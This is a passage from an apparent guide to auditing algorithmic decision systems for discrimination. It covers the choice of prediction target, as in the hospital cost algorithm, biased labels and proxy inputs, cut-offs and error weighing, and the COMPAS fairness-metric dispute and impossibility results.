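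The timesheets in this example may be correct, and the model may predict lateness very well. Its accuracy figure won't reveal the problem, because the builders calculate it against the same timesheets. Deciding how much weight to give punctuality relative to the quality of someone's work is a judgment about what the employer values, not a statistical question. Builders can easily make that judgment by default when they pick the column that is easiest to obtain. The auditor has to find out who made it and what else they considered.

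### Health-care costs as a target

Some of the best evidence on the effect of a prediction target comes from an American hospital. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

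Obermeyer and colleagues could examine an algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Outside researchers rarely get such access. The algorithm did not use race, yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

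The algorithm's target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it predicted this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration only against the target would have passed the algorithm. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, if a health system spends less on one group at the same level of illness, an accurate prediction of cost will understate that group's illness.

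The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk, and their share of the hospital's total costs and chronic illness.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
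| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share of selected patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The last model was less useful to anyone mainly interested in spending, because its patients accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost. But they accounted for considerably more of the illness that the programme existed to manage.

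The paper's summary gives a much larger change in the Black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This change comes from a simulation, though readers can easily mistake it for the effect of a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That requires knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, information that is not available when a model makes its prediction, so the retraining figures are the better guide to what a different target can achieve.

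Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the original target caused the disparity, although some improvement was expected because the new target included health, which the test measured.

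Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too. A condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed. The 26.7% may therefore still be too low. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

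### Comparing possible targets

An auditor can repeat this experiment on any system whose training data survive, provided the organisation recorded more than one plausible target.

1. Ask the organisation to state what it wants the system to find, without naming a data field.
2. List the recorded quantities that could reasonably stand for it, including those the builders rejected. An employer might have supervisors' ratings, output, and retention after a year.
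3. Train one model on each target with the same past cases, inputs and method, and score people held back from training.
4. Select the same number of people with each model and compare the groups' shares. The employer with 528 interview places would fill all 528 each time.
5. Check each model against the other targets, as in the hospital table, and check whether people from different groups with equal scores differ on those targets.
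6. Ask the organisation to defend its target in light of the results.

If the groups' shares change a lot while the models predict the other targets about as well, the organisation needs a good reason for its choice of target. If the shares barely change, the target may not be the source of the disparity. But the comparison can't include a quantity that nobody recorded, and the candidate targets may share a flaw. For example, a prejudiced supervisor can affect ratings, promotions and resignations, and models trained on each of these would then produce similar shares because all three targets reflect the same prejudice.

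### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues think that organisations should often not build machine-learning models to predict people's futures and make decisions about them accordingly, a practice they call predictive optimization. They selected eight systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages for close study. These included the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, HireVue's hiring assessments and Upstart's credit model. They raise seven objections, argue that redesign cannot easily remove them, and conclude that developers should have to justify any such system before using it.

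One of their objections is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra support will do little if she is leaving to move to another city. The decision may also change the outcome. A higher bail amount can make reoffending more likely, and a higher interest rate can make default more likely. Another objection concerns accuracy, which developers often report as the AUC. This is the chance that the model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it, a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63.

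The evidence against the eight systems is more uneven than the general conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues mark each objection to each system as resting on concrete or partial evidence. Partial evidence includes studies of related systems and the researchers' own reasoning. For Velogica, a life-insurance model, all seven objections rest on partial evidence. Wang and colleagues blame corporate secrecy, with some justification, but partial evidence is a better reason to question a developer than to reach a verdict on its system.

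Defenders of prediction usually reply that algorithms should be compared with human decision-makers. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that people can decide without spelling out their goals. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that how we judge an algorithm depends on whether we compare it with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with the decisions of an ideal world. Real decisions seem the right comparison for an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system, because an ideal process is not available.

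The reply is weaker than its supporters suggest. An organisation that relies on it needs evidence of how its own recruiters or loan officers performed. The organisation also has options besides a model and unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues propose fixed eligibility categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and cite evidence that simple formulas can match machine learning on a range of tasks. Even a model that discriminates less than the recruiters it replaced can be unlawful if the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

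Wang and colleagues accept that higher-stakes decisions need more justification. Pre-trial detention, which a defendant can't avoid by going elsewhere, needs much more than choosing who sees a travel advertisement. An auditor of a high-stakes system should ask for records showing that the organisation considered not using prediction.

### The training data

A sensible target can still produce a discriminatory model if the past cases are unsuitable, for example because they include too few people from a group. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, imagines that the number of children a borrower has predicts default among white borrowers but not among others. A model without access to race gives the number of children the same weight for everyone, and if most of the records come from white borrowers, that weight will reflect their behaviour. A representative sample doesn't solve this, since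 Black applicants made fewer than 10% of the US mortgage applications reported for 2000. Some people are missing from the data entirely. About 15% of Black and Latino consumers have no credit record, compared with 9% of white consumers.

Data from places unlike those where a tool is used can cause similar harm. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

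The basic check is to count each group's records in the training set, compare its share of the records with its share of the people the system will score, and compare errors by group on cases held back from training. The auditor can also retrain the model on progressively larger samples of the smaller group. If errors for that group are still falling when the records run out, more data would probably help. These checks miss differences between the people in the data and the rest of their group. For example, if a company's records on 500 women all come from one department, the held-back cases for women will come from that department too.

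The records may also contain past prejudice. A label is the recorded value of the target for one past case, and if a person assigned it, the model learns to imitate that person. One medical school trained an admissions system on files from years when its staff chose the students. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce. The tool learned to penalise women's résumés, according to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* by the Leadership Conference, a US civil rights coalition. The Massachusetts attorney general complained, among other things, that Earnest, the student lender, trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

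*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives how much of this prejudice reaches the model. Suppose each recorded rating equals an applicant's true quality plus an error that depends on sex, and the model estimates these ratings perfectly from what it can see of an application. Now change the signals in the application from female to male. The prediction will rise by

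bias with accurate labels + (difference in labelling error between men and women) × (rise in the probability that the applicant is male, given what the model sees).

If past reviewers overrated men by 5 points and underrated women by 5, the difference in error is 10 points. If male signals raise the probability that an applicant is a man from 30% to 80%, the labels contribute 10 × 0.5, or 5 points in favour of men. They would contribute nothing if the inputs contained no sign of sex. Because of the first term, a model can favour men even when every label is accurate, presumably because it uses signs of sex to predict qualities that the application leaves out.

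A model can also enlarge a bias in its data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) presents evidence that logistic regression, a common statistical method, enlarges the bias in the records behind COMPAS. This evidence comes from one dataset, but a cut-off could have such an effect elsewhere. Suppose recruiters approved 55% of applicants from group A and 45% of equally able applicants from group B. If the inputs reveal group membership and nothing else useful, the model will score everyone in A at 0.55 and everyone in B at 0.45. A cut-off of 0.50 would then approve all of A and none of B.

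To check the labels, the auditor needs a second measurement that does not rely on the suspect judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' blood tests. An employer could ask new reviewers to rate a random sample of old applications, with names and other group signals removed, and compare the new ratings with the old. It also helps to compare labels from different reviewers and to find out whether software generated any of them, because semi-automated labelling can compound existing biases. The second measurement may have biases of its own, and new reviewers can judge only what is in the file. Rereading arrest reports, for example, will not reveal offences that police failed to record. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls measurement bias inevitable, so the realistic aim is to estimate its size and direction.

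The selective labels problem can arise even if every label is accurate. Upstart sees defaults only among people who received loans, and HireVue trains its models on people the employer has already hired. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

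The direction of the error depends on how the earlier selection worked. Suppose loan officers approved applicants from group B only if they made an exceptional impression in person, and nobody recorded those impressions. Those borrowers would repay unusually well, and a model trained on their files would be too optimistic about other applicants from B. Past treatment can also distort outcomes. One hospital model rated asthma patients as less likely to need readmission because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

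An auditor should first find out what share of each group's past applicants have a known outcome, then calculate the error rates under extreme assumptions about the rest. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, an employer that had hired only the 40 above the cut-off would have seen 30 good performers and 10 poor ones. The false negative rate would be zero if all 60 rejected applicants would have performed badly, and 67% (60 out of 90) if they would all have performed well. The employer could not have known that the true rate was 25%.

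An organisation can better estimate how rejected applicants would have done by accepting a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and recording their outcomes. Where that is too costly, it can compare lenient and strict decision-makers who handled similar cases. A sample taken only from near the cut-off reveals little about applicants far below it, and the comparison fails if the strict decision-makers received harder cases. Neither method covers people who never applied.

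### The inputs

US lenders have long checked model inputs for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 35 people in and around the industry, describes the usual review. A reviewer checks the list of variables for protected characteristics and asks whether each of the others has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. An analyst then measures how strongly each variable correlates with a protected characteristic. Institutions often sort variables into a red list of those that models may not use, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

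This review catches obvious proxies, but it examines variables one at a time. Gillis tested the approach with real mortgage applications from the Boston area and simulated defaults. She trained one model without race and another without race or the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers was smaller in the second model but did not disappear. It narrowed partly because the second model had fewer variables to tell any borrowers apart. Together, the remaining inputs could still carry information about race.

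Intuition is also unreliable for deciding which inputs to remove. A postcode may indicate a borrower's race, but it is also related to local house prices, which affect default. Gillis distinguishes two problems with inputs. An input may accurately record a disadvantage, such as a woman's lower income after discrimination at work, or it may measure the person badly, as when an income figure misses earnings from irregular jobs. A lender can address the second problem by verifying income from several sources.

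In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse, Wallace and Stanton propose a statistical rule for testing each input variable. The analyst separates the part of the variable that is related to the target from the part that is not, and excludes the variable if the unrelated part correlates with a protected characteristic. Commuting distance would fail if it still varied with race after the analyst had accounted for its link with staff turnover. The rule makes the organisation connect each input with its purpose, but a flawed target undermines it. If the target were health-care cost, an input could pass because it predicted low spending on Black patients.

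An auditor can examine the inputs together by training a second model to predict group membership from everything the first model uses, then measuring its AUC on people held back from training. If the organisation never recorded race, the auditor has to estimate it first. In the Boston data, Gillis used the other variables to predict whether a borrower was older than the local median (AUC 0.84) and the borrower's marital status (AUC 0.90), so deleting age or marital status from that dataset would conceal very little.

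A high AUC shows that the inputs contain information about group membership, not that the decision model uses it. A model can also discriminate when the AUC is low. If 2% of women's résumés mention a women's college and no men's do, an AUC based on that fact alone is only 0.51, but a model could reject every one of those women. The auditor should therefore look for rare inputs that occur almost entirely in one group.

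Ferrara proposes a test of how the model uses the information. The test divides each person's prediction among the inputs with Shapley values, a standard method of attributing a result to its contributors. A second model then predicts the person's group from those contributions. This can expose a system that favours a group through one input and penalises it through another, so that the selection rates are equal. Ferrara regards any accuracy better than chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently. That seems too strict for a legal audit, because the second model could also beat chance if one group had more relevant experience. The result is better used to decide which inputs to investigate.

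A model can pass a test for proxies and still produce unequal outcomes. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* reports that an independent monitor found no proxies for race in Upstart's model, but did find that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates.

### Removing the protected characteristic

Organisations often defend a model by pointing out that it isn't given anyone's race or sex. This may help to answer a claim of disparate treatment, but it is very weak evidence about disparities, as a small invented example shows.

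Suppose 200 borrowers from group A default at a rate of 10%, and 200 from group B at a rate of 20%. A model with group as an input predicts those rates, a gap of 10 percentage points. If postcode replaces group as the input, and everyone in A lives in one postcode and everyone in B in another, the predictions don't change. If postcode matches group for only 90% of people in each group, the model predicts 11% for the first postcode and 19% for the second. The average prediction is then 11.8% for A and 18.2% for B, so 6.4 points of the gap remain.

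Deletion can also create a gap that would not otherwise exist. Gillis describes a lender that can't observe ability and uses college attendance instead, in a society where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. To put invented numbers on her example, suppose that half of each group has high ability and defaults at 10%, while the other half has low ability and defaults at 30%, so both groups default at 20% overall. Everyone with high ability in group A attended college, but discrimination kept out half of those with high ability in group B. Nobody with low ability attended.

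| Group and education | Borrowers | Defaults | Prediction without group | Prediction with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attended college | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| A, did not attend | 100 | 30 | 26% | 30% |
| B, attended college | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| B, did not attend | 150 | 35 | 26% | 23% |

Without group membership, the model must give everyone who did not attend college the same predicted default risk of 26%, or 65 defaults among 250 people. Its average prediction is 18% for group A and 22% for group B, although the two groups are equally likely to default. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would overcharge B and undercharge A. A model that uses group membership can account for the able people whom colleges excluded, and its average prediction is 20% for both groups. If A had four times as many borrowers as B, the gap in average predictions from the model without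 group membership would grow from 4 points to about 4.5, because A's borrowers would dominate the estimate for people who did not attend college.

Adding the protected characteristic doesn't always reduce a disparity, and is unlikely to where the characteristic is directly related to the outcome, as in the postcode example. Gillis concludes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which effect it will have, and recommends testing a model's results instead of restricting its inputs. Evidence from actual lending supports her caution. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) examines about 80,000 personal loans that an online lender priced without using race or gender. It still finds disparities favouring men and Black borrowers, a pattern few people would have guessed from the list of inputs, and traces them to poor calibration.

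In the United States, a lender that gave its model the borrower's race to correct the college problem would risk a disparate treatment claim, though some scholars think the law allows more than lenders assume. A safer remedy is a better measure of ability to repay, such as verified income. The auditor still needs to know each person's group, because detecting either problem requires comparing the groups.

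### Records to request

An auditor needs at least the business case, the written definition of the target, the stored training data and the list of inputs. The auditor should also request the records below, early and in their original form, because a summary written for the audit may give reasons that nobody considered at the time. Black and colleagues found that the people who build models at many US lenders may not see data on race. Results by group may therefore be available only from a separate compliance team. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes "data bias profiles" with the EU's AI Act in mind, but an auditor shouldn't count on finding one.

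- On the decision to predict: any evidence of how the previous process performed, and the alternatives to a model that managers considered.
- On the target: the name of whoever approved it, and any comparison of whom each candidate would select.
- On the past cases: the dates and places that the data cover, and the rules for excluding records.
- On the labels: who or what assigned them, the instructions they followed, and the results of any second review.
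- On missing outcomes: the number of people in each group whose outcome nobody observed, the selection rules in force at the time, and the results of any trial below the cut-off.
- On the inputs: the source of each variable, including those calculated from other variables, and the results of proxy tests on single variables and on the whole set.

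## Auditing the cut-off and the weighing of errors

Even when a model has a well-chosen target and good data, the organisation must still decide what score is high enough for selection. This cut-off implicitly sets how many suitable people the organisation will turn away to avoid selecting one unsuitable person. An auditor can calculate that number from the cut-off and ask the organisation to justify it.

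### The weighing implied by a cut-off

Suppose an employer's scores are calibrated, so that an applicant with a score of p has a probability p of performing well. Let c1 be the cost of a wrong selection, here an interview wasted on an unsuitable applicant, and c2 the cost of a wrong rejection, here a suitable applicant missed. Interviewing the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, and rejecting her has an expected cost of p × c2. Interviewing is at least as good as rejecting when

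p ≥ c1 / (c1 + c2).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed suitable applicant counts four times as much as a wasted interview, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The table applies both weighings to the earlier example of 100 scored applicants, with a wasted interview counting as one unit.

| Cut-off | Interviews | Wasted interviews | Suitable applicants missed | Total cost if errors count equally | Total cost if a missed applicant counts four times |
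|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 24 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 40 |
| None | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The 20 applicants with a score of 0.3 account for the difference between the two middle rows. Interviewing them finds six good performers and wastes 14 interviews. This is worthwhile only if missing a good performer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as wasting an interview.

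Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a longer formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The short formula gives the same answer if c1 and c2 measure the loss compared with the correct decision about the same person. This matters when correct decisions also do harm. Detention burdens the public and the defendant even when it prevents a violent crime. If the benefit of preventing the crime is twice the burden of detention, the cut-off is 50%, not the 33% an auditor would get by entering 1 and 2 for c1 and c2 in the short formula.

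To recover the weighing from a cut-off t already in use, the auditor rearranges the formula to c2/c1 = (1 − t)/t, where c1 is the weight given to a wasted interview and c2 the weight given to a missed applicant. A cut-off of 0.8 gives 0.25, so the employer is acting as if one wasted interview were as bad as four missed applicants. The auditor must first convert the cut-off into a probability, because a vendor's score of 70 out of 100 may not mean a 70% chance of success. To do this, the auditor checks how often people in past cases who scored close to the cut-off succeeded.

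The auditor should next ask who chose the cut-off and why. Sometimes it was the software's default. Sometimes a data scientist picked the value that gave the highest accuracy, which treats all errors as equally bad because accuracy counts each error once. Or the employer may have had 528 interview places and filled them from the top of the list. The cut-off then reflects the number of places more than any view about errors, and the auditor should ask who fixed that number. The auditor should also ask whose losses the weighing includes. An employer's estimate of c2 normally covers the value of a good employee to the firm but leaves out the applicant's loss from being rejected.

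### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and judges in some places consult the score when deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

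| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend who scored 5 or more | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended who scored 4 or less | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision: share of those who scored 5 or more who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

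ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. As Hellman recounts in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the company stressed that a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found the same pattern in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

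Some of the criticism concerned the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the precision figures, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Other critics thought that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that only scores of 8 or more should count as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates persists at the higher cut-off. She also thought that this cut-off fitted badly with published estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. If about 60% of people who score 7 reoffend and a court still treats them as low risk, it is acting as if a false negative were at most two-thirds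 as bad as a false positive (0.4/0.6). Under the formula, a ratio of 15 would put the cut-off at about a 6% chance of reoffending, and nearly every defendant in Broward County would count as high risk. So the published estimates and the proposed cut-off can't both reflect what the courts want.

### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were both describing the same table correctly. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, equal precision forces the error rates apart.

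Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, so that pN people reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those people whom the tool flags, which gives TPR × pN true positives. Precision, which statisticians call the positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, leaving

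FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. In the first group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend. A precision of 0.7 means it also wrongly flags about 77 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 0.11. In the second group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 who reoffend and wrongly flags about 129 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 0.26. Although the tool has the same precision and true positive rate in both groups, people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the second.

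An organisation could close this gap by changing one of the other terms, but it may not want the result. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same precision for both races, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a cut-off. No method can both calibrate scores within each group and give people with the same outcome the same average score in every group, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending, x the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not. In a calibrated group the average score equals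 the base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups while x and y stay the same, the equation holds for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Coming close to meeting all the conditions requires coming close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) found, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, that a condition weaker than calibration also conflicts with equal error rates, except in trivial cases. The condition requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores match the gap between their base rates.

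The theorems are less restrictive than people sometimes assume. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a single cut-off. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, suppose a tool flags 320 people in the first group, of whom 180 reoffend, and 400 in the second, of whom 300 reoffend. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The tool can stay calibrated and use a single cut-off of 0.5 if it gives flagged people scores of 0.56 in the first group and 0.75 in the second, and everyone else 0.18 and 0.33. Precision is then unequal, at 56% and 75%. Reich and Vijaykumar's method eliminated the error gap in COMPAS while keeping it calibrated. An organisation that calls a gap in error rates mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to say what it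 was holding fixed.

### The case for and against each measure

An auditor can check whether groups are selected at equal rates even if the recorded outcomes are missing or prejudiced, because the check doesn't use outcomes. Chouldechova thinks the measure suits employment and university admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The usual objection is that it ignores any real difference in qualifications. It can also miss careless treatment, since an employer could choose the best applicants from one group and pick the same share of the other at random. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, regard the four-fifths rule, the most familiar comparison of selection rates, as a crude test that flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny.

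If a score is equally calibrated, it corresponds to the same risk in every group. Without equal calibration, a single cut-off holds different groups to different standards of risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. If a court detained everyone with that score, 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants it detained would not have been rearrested, just as if it had openly set a lower bar for detaining Black defendants. COMPAS scores were miscalibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men more than 60%, so a woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

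A discriminatory system can still easily be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. In his district 20% of each race reoffend, and he detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores those records for white defendants and gives them all 20%. His scores are calibrated and his cut-off is the same for everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants. A lender could do something similar by scoring applicants on their postcode alone. An auditor who finds good calibration should still check whether the model uses equally detailed information about each group. The auditor should also check whether the target is sound, since the hospital algorithm that predicted costs was calibrated too.

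Hellman instead objects that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. This objection seems to underrate calibration, because a wrong belief about someone's risk leads directly to different treatment at the cut-off, as Long's example shows.

Equal error rates most closely address the complaint of someone who would not have reoffended, that people like him were more likely to be labelled high-risk if they were Black. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average difference in sentence between the groups, among people who do not reoffend, is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points, a label that added 12 months would make the average sentence for people who do not reoffend about two and a half months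 longer if they were Black. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants before she adjusted for these differences, and 1.72 times as high afterwards.

### Do unequal error rates reveal discrimination?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think error rates are a poor guide to whether a decision-maker has held two groups to the same standard. Suppose a court knows everyone's risk exactly and detains people whose risk is above 50%. Group X has 75 people with a risk of 20% and 25 with a risk of 60%, while group Y has 25 people with a risk of 20% and 75 with a risk of 60%.

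| | Detained | Detained who would not reoffend | All who would not reoffend | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 25 | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| Group Y | 75 | 30 | 50 | 60% |

The court has estimated everyone's risk correctly and applied one standard, but the false positive rates are far apart because more people in Y are above the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would show in how the court treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off, while an error rate averages over everyone beyond it.

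The researchers then estimated the effects of equalising false positive rates or detention rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. A single cut-off gave false positive rates of 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Equalising these rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would have released. Equalising detention rates instead would have increased violent crime by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been low-risk.

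Worse predictions can also equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants until their false positive rate fell to that of white defendants. This lowered the model's AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, so it could barely distinguish risky defendants from safe ones, and which of them it detained was largely a matter of chance.

The arithmetic of this argument is hard to dispute, but the argument assumes that risk measured from arrests matches real risk. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate both their base rate and their individual risk, and a calibrated score will reproduce the exaggeration. Chouldechova points out that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and Goel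 accept that arrest data can be biased in this way. They suggest predicting arrests for violence, where they think the bias is smaller, and note that the rates still differed on this measure, at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants.

Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not in itself unfair, but gives good reason to suspect biased data or a system that compounds an earlier injustice. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness, including those that treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, reflect the decision-maker's interests. He would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. That is a fair criticism of the calculations for weighing errors above, which depend on what a court or lender counts as a benefit, but few auditors have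 the data to do what he proposes.

Hellman's position is the most useful for an auditor. A gap in error rates is a reason to investigate, and the investigation should include people close to the cut-off. If, among applicants who barely earned an interview, those from group B later perform better than those from group A, the employer has probably demanded more of B. If they perform equally well, differing base rates may explain the gap, and the auditor should then check whether the performance records are biased.

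None of these measures is a legal test in itself, but each can supply evidence on a legal question.

| Measure compared across groups | Legal question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Whether there is a disparity (US, first step) or a particular disadvantage (EU and UK) | What caused the difference and whether it is justified |
| Calibration | Whether the score is related to the job or other purpose for each group (US, second step; proportionality in the EU and UK) | Whether the target is a good one, and whether a less harmful model exists |
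| Error rates | None directly, though a gap may suggest where to look for a less discriminatory alternative (US, third step) | Whether the gap comes from the model, the records or the base rates |

Unequal errors can also matter under laws that don't mention discrimination. Chien and colleagues record that in the Rite Aid case, the alleged false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers.

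### Separate cut-offs for different groups

An organisation that wants equal selection rates or equal false positive rates can usually get them by giving each group its own cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, among all rules that achieve either kind of equality, the one with the greatest overall benefit ranks people by risk and applies a separate cut-off to each group. If neither kind of equality is required, the best rule is a single cut-off for everyone.

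The employer with 2,000 applicants could equalise its selection rates at 26.4% by interviewing 317 people from group A and 211 from group B. Compared with the present result, 43 places would pass from the lowest-scoring interviewees in A to the highest-scoring people it had rejected in B. In Broward County, if the best single cut-off were a 25% risk of violence, equal false positive rates would need cut-offs of 31% for one race and 17% for the other. (Corbett-Davies and Goel assign the 31% to white defendants, but their own argument requires the higher figure for Black defendants, so this looks like a slip.)

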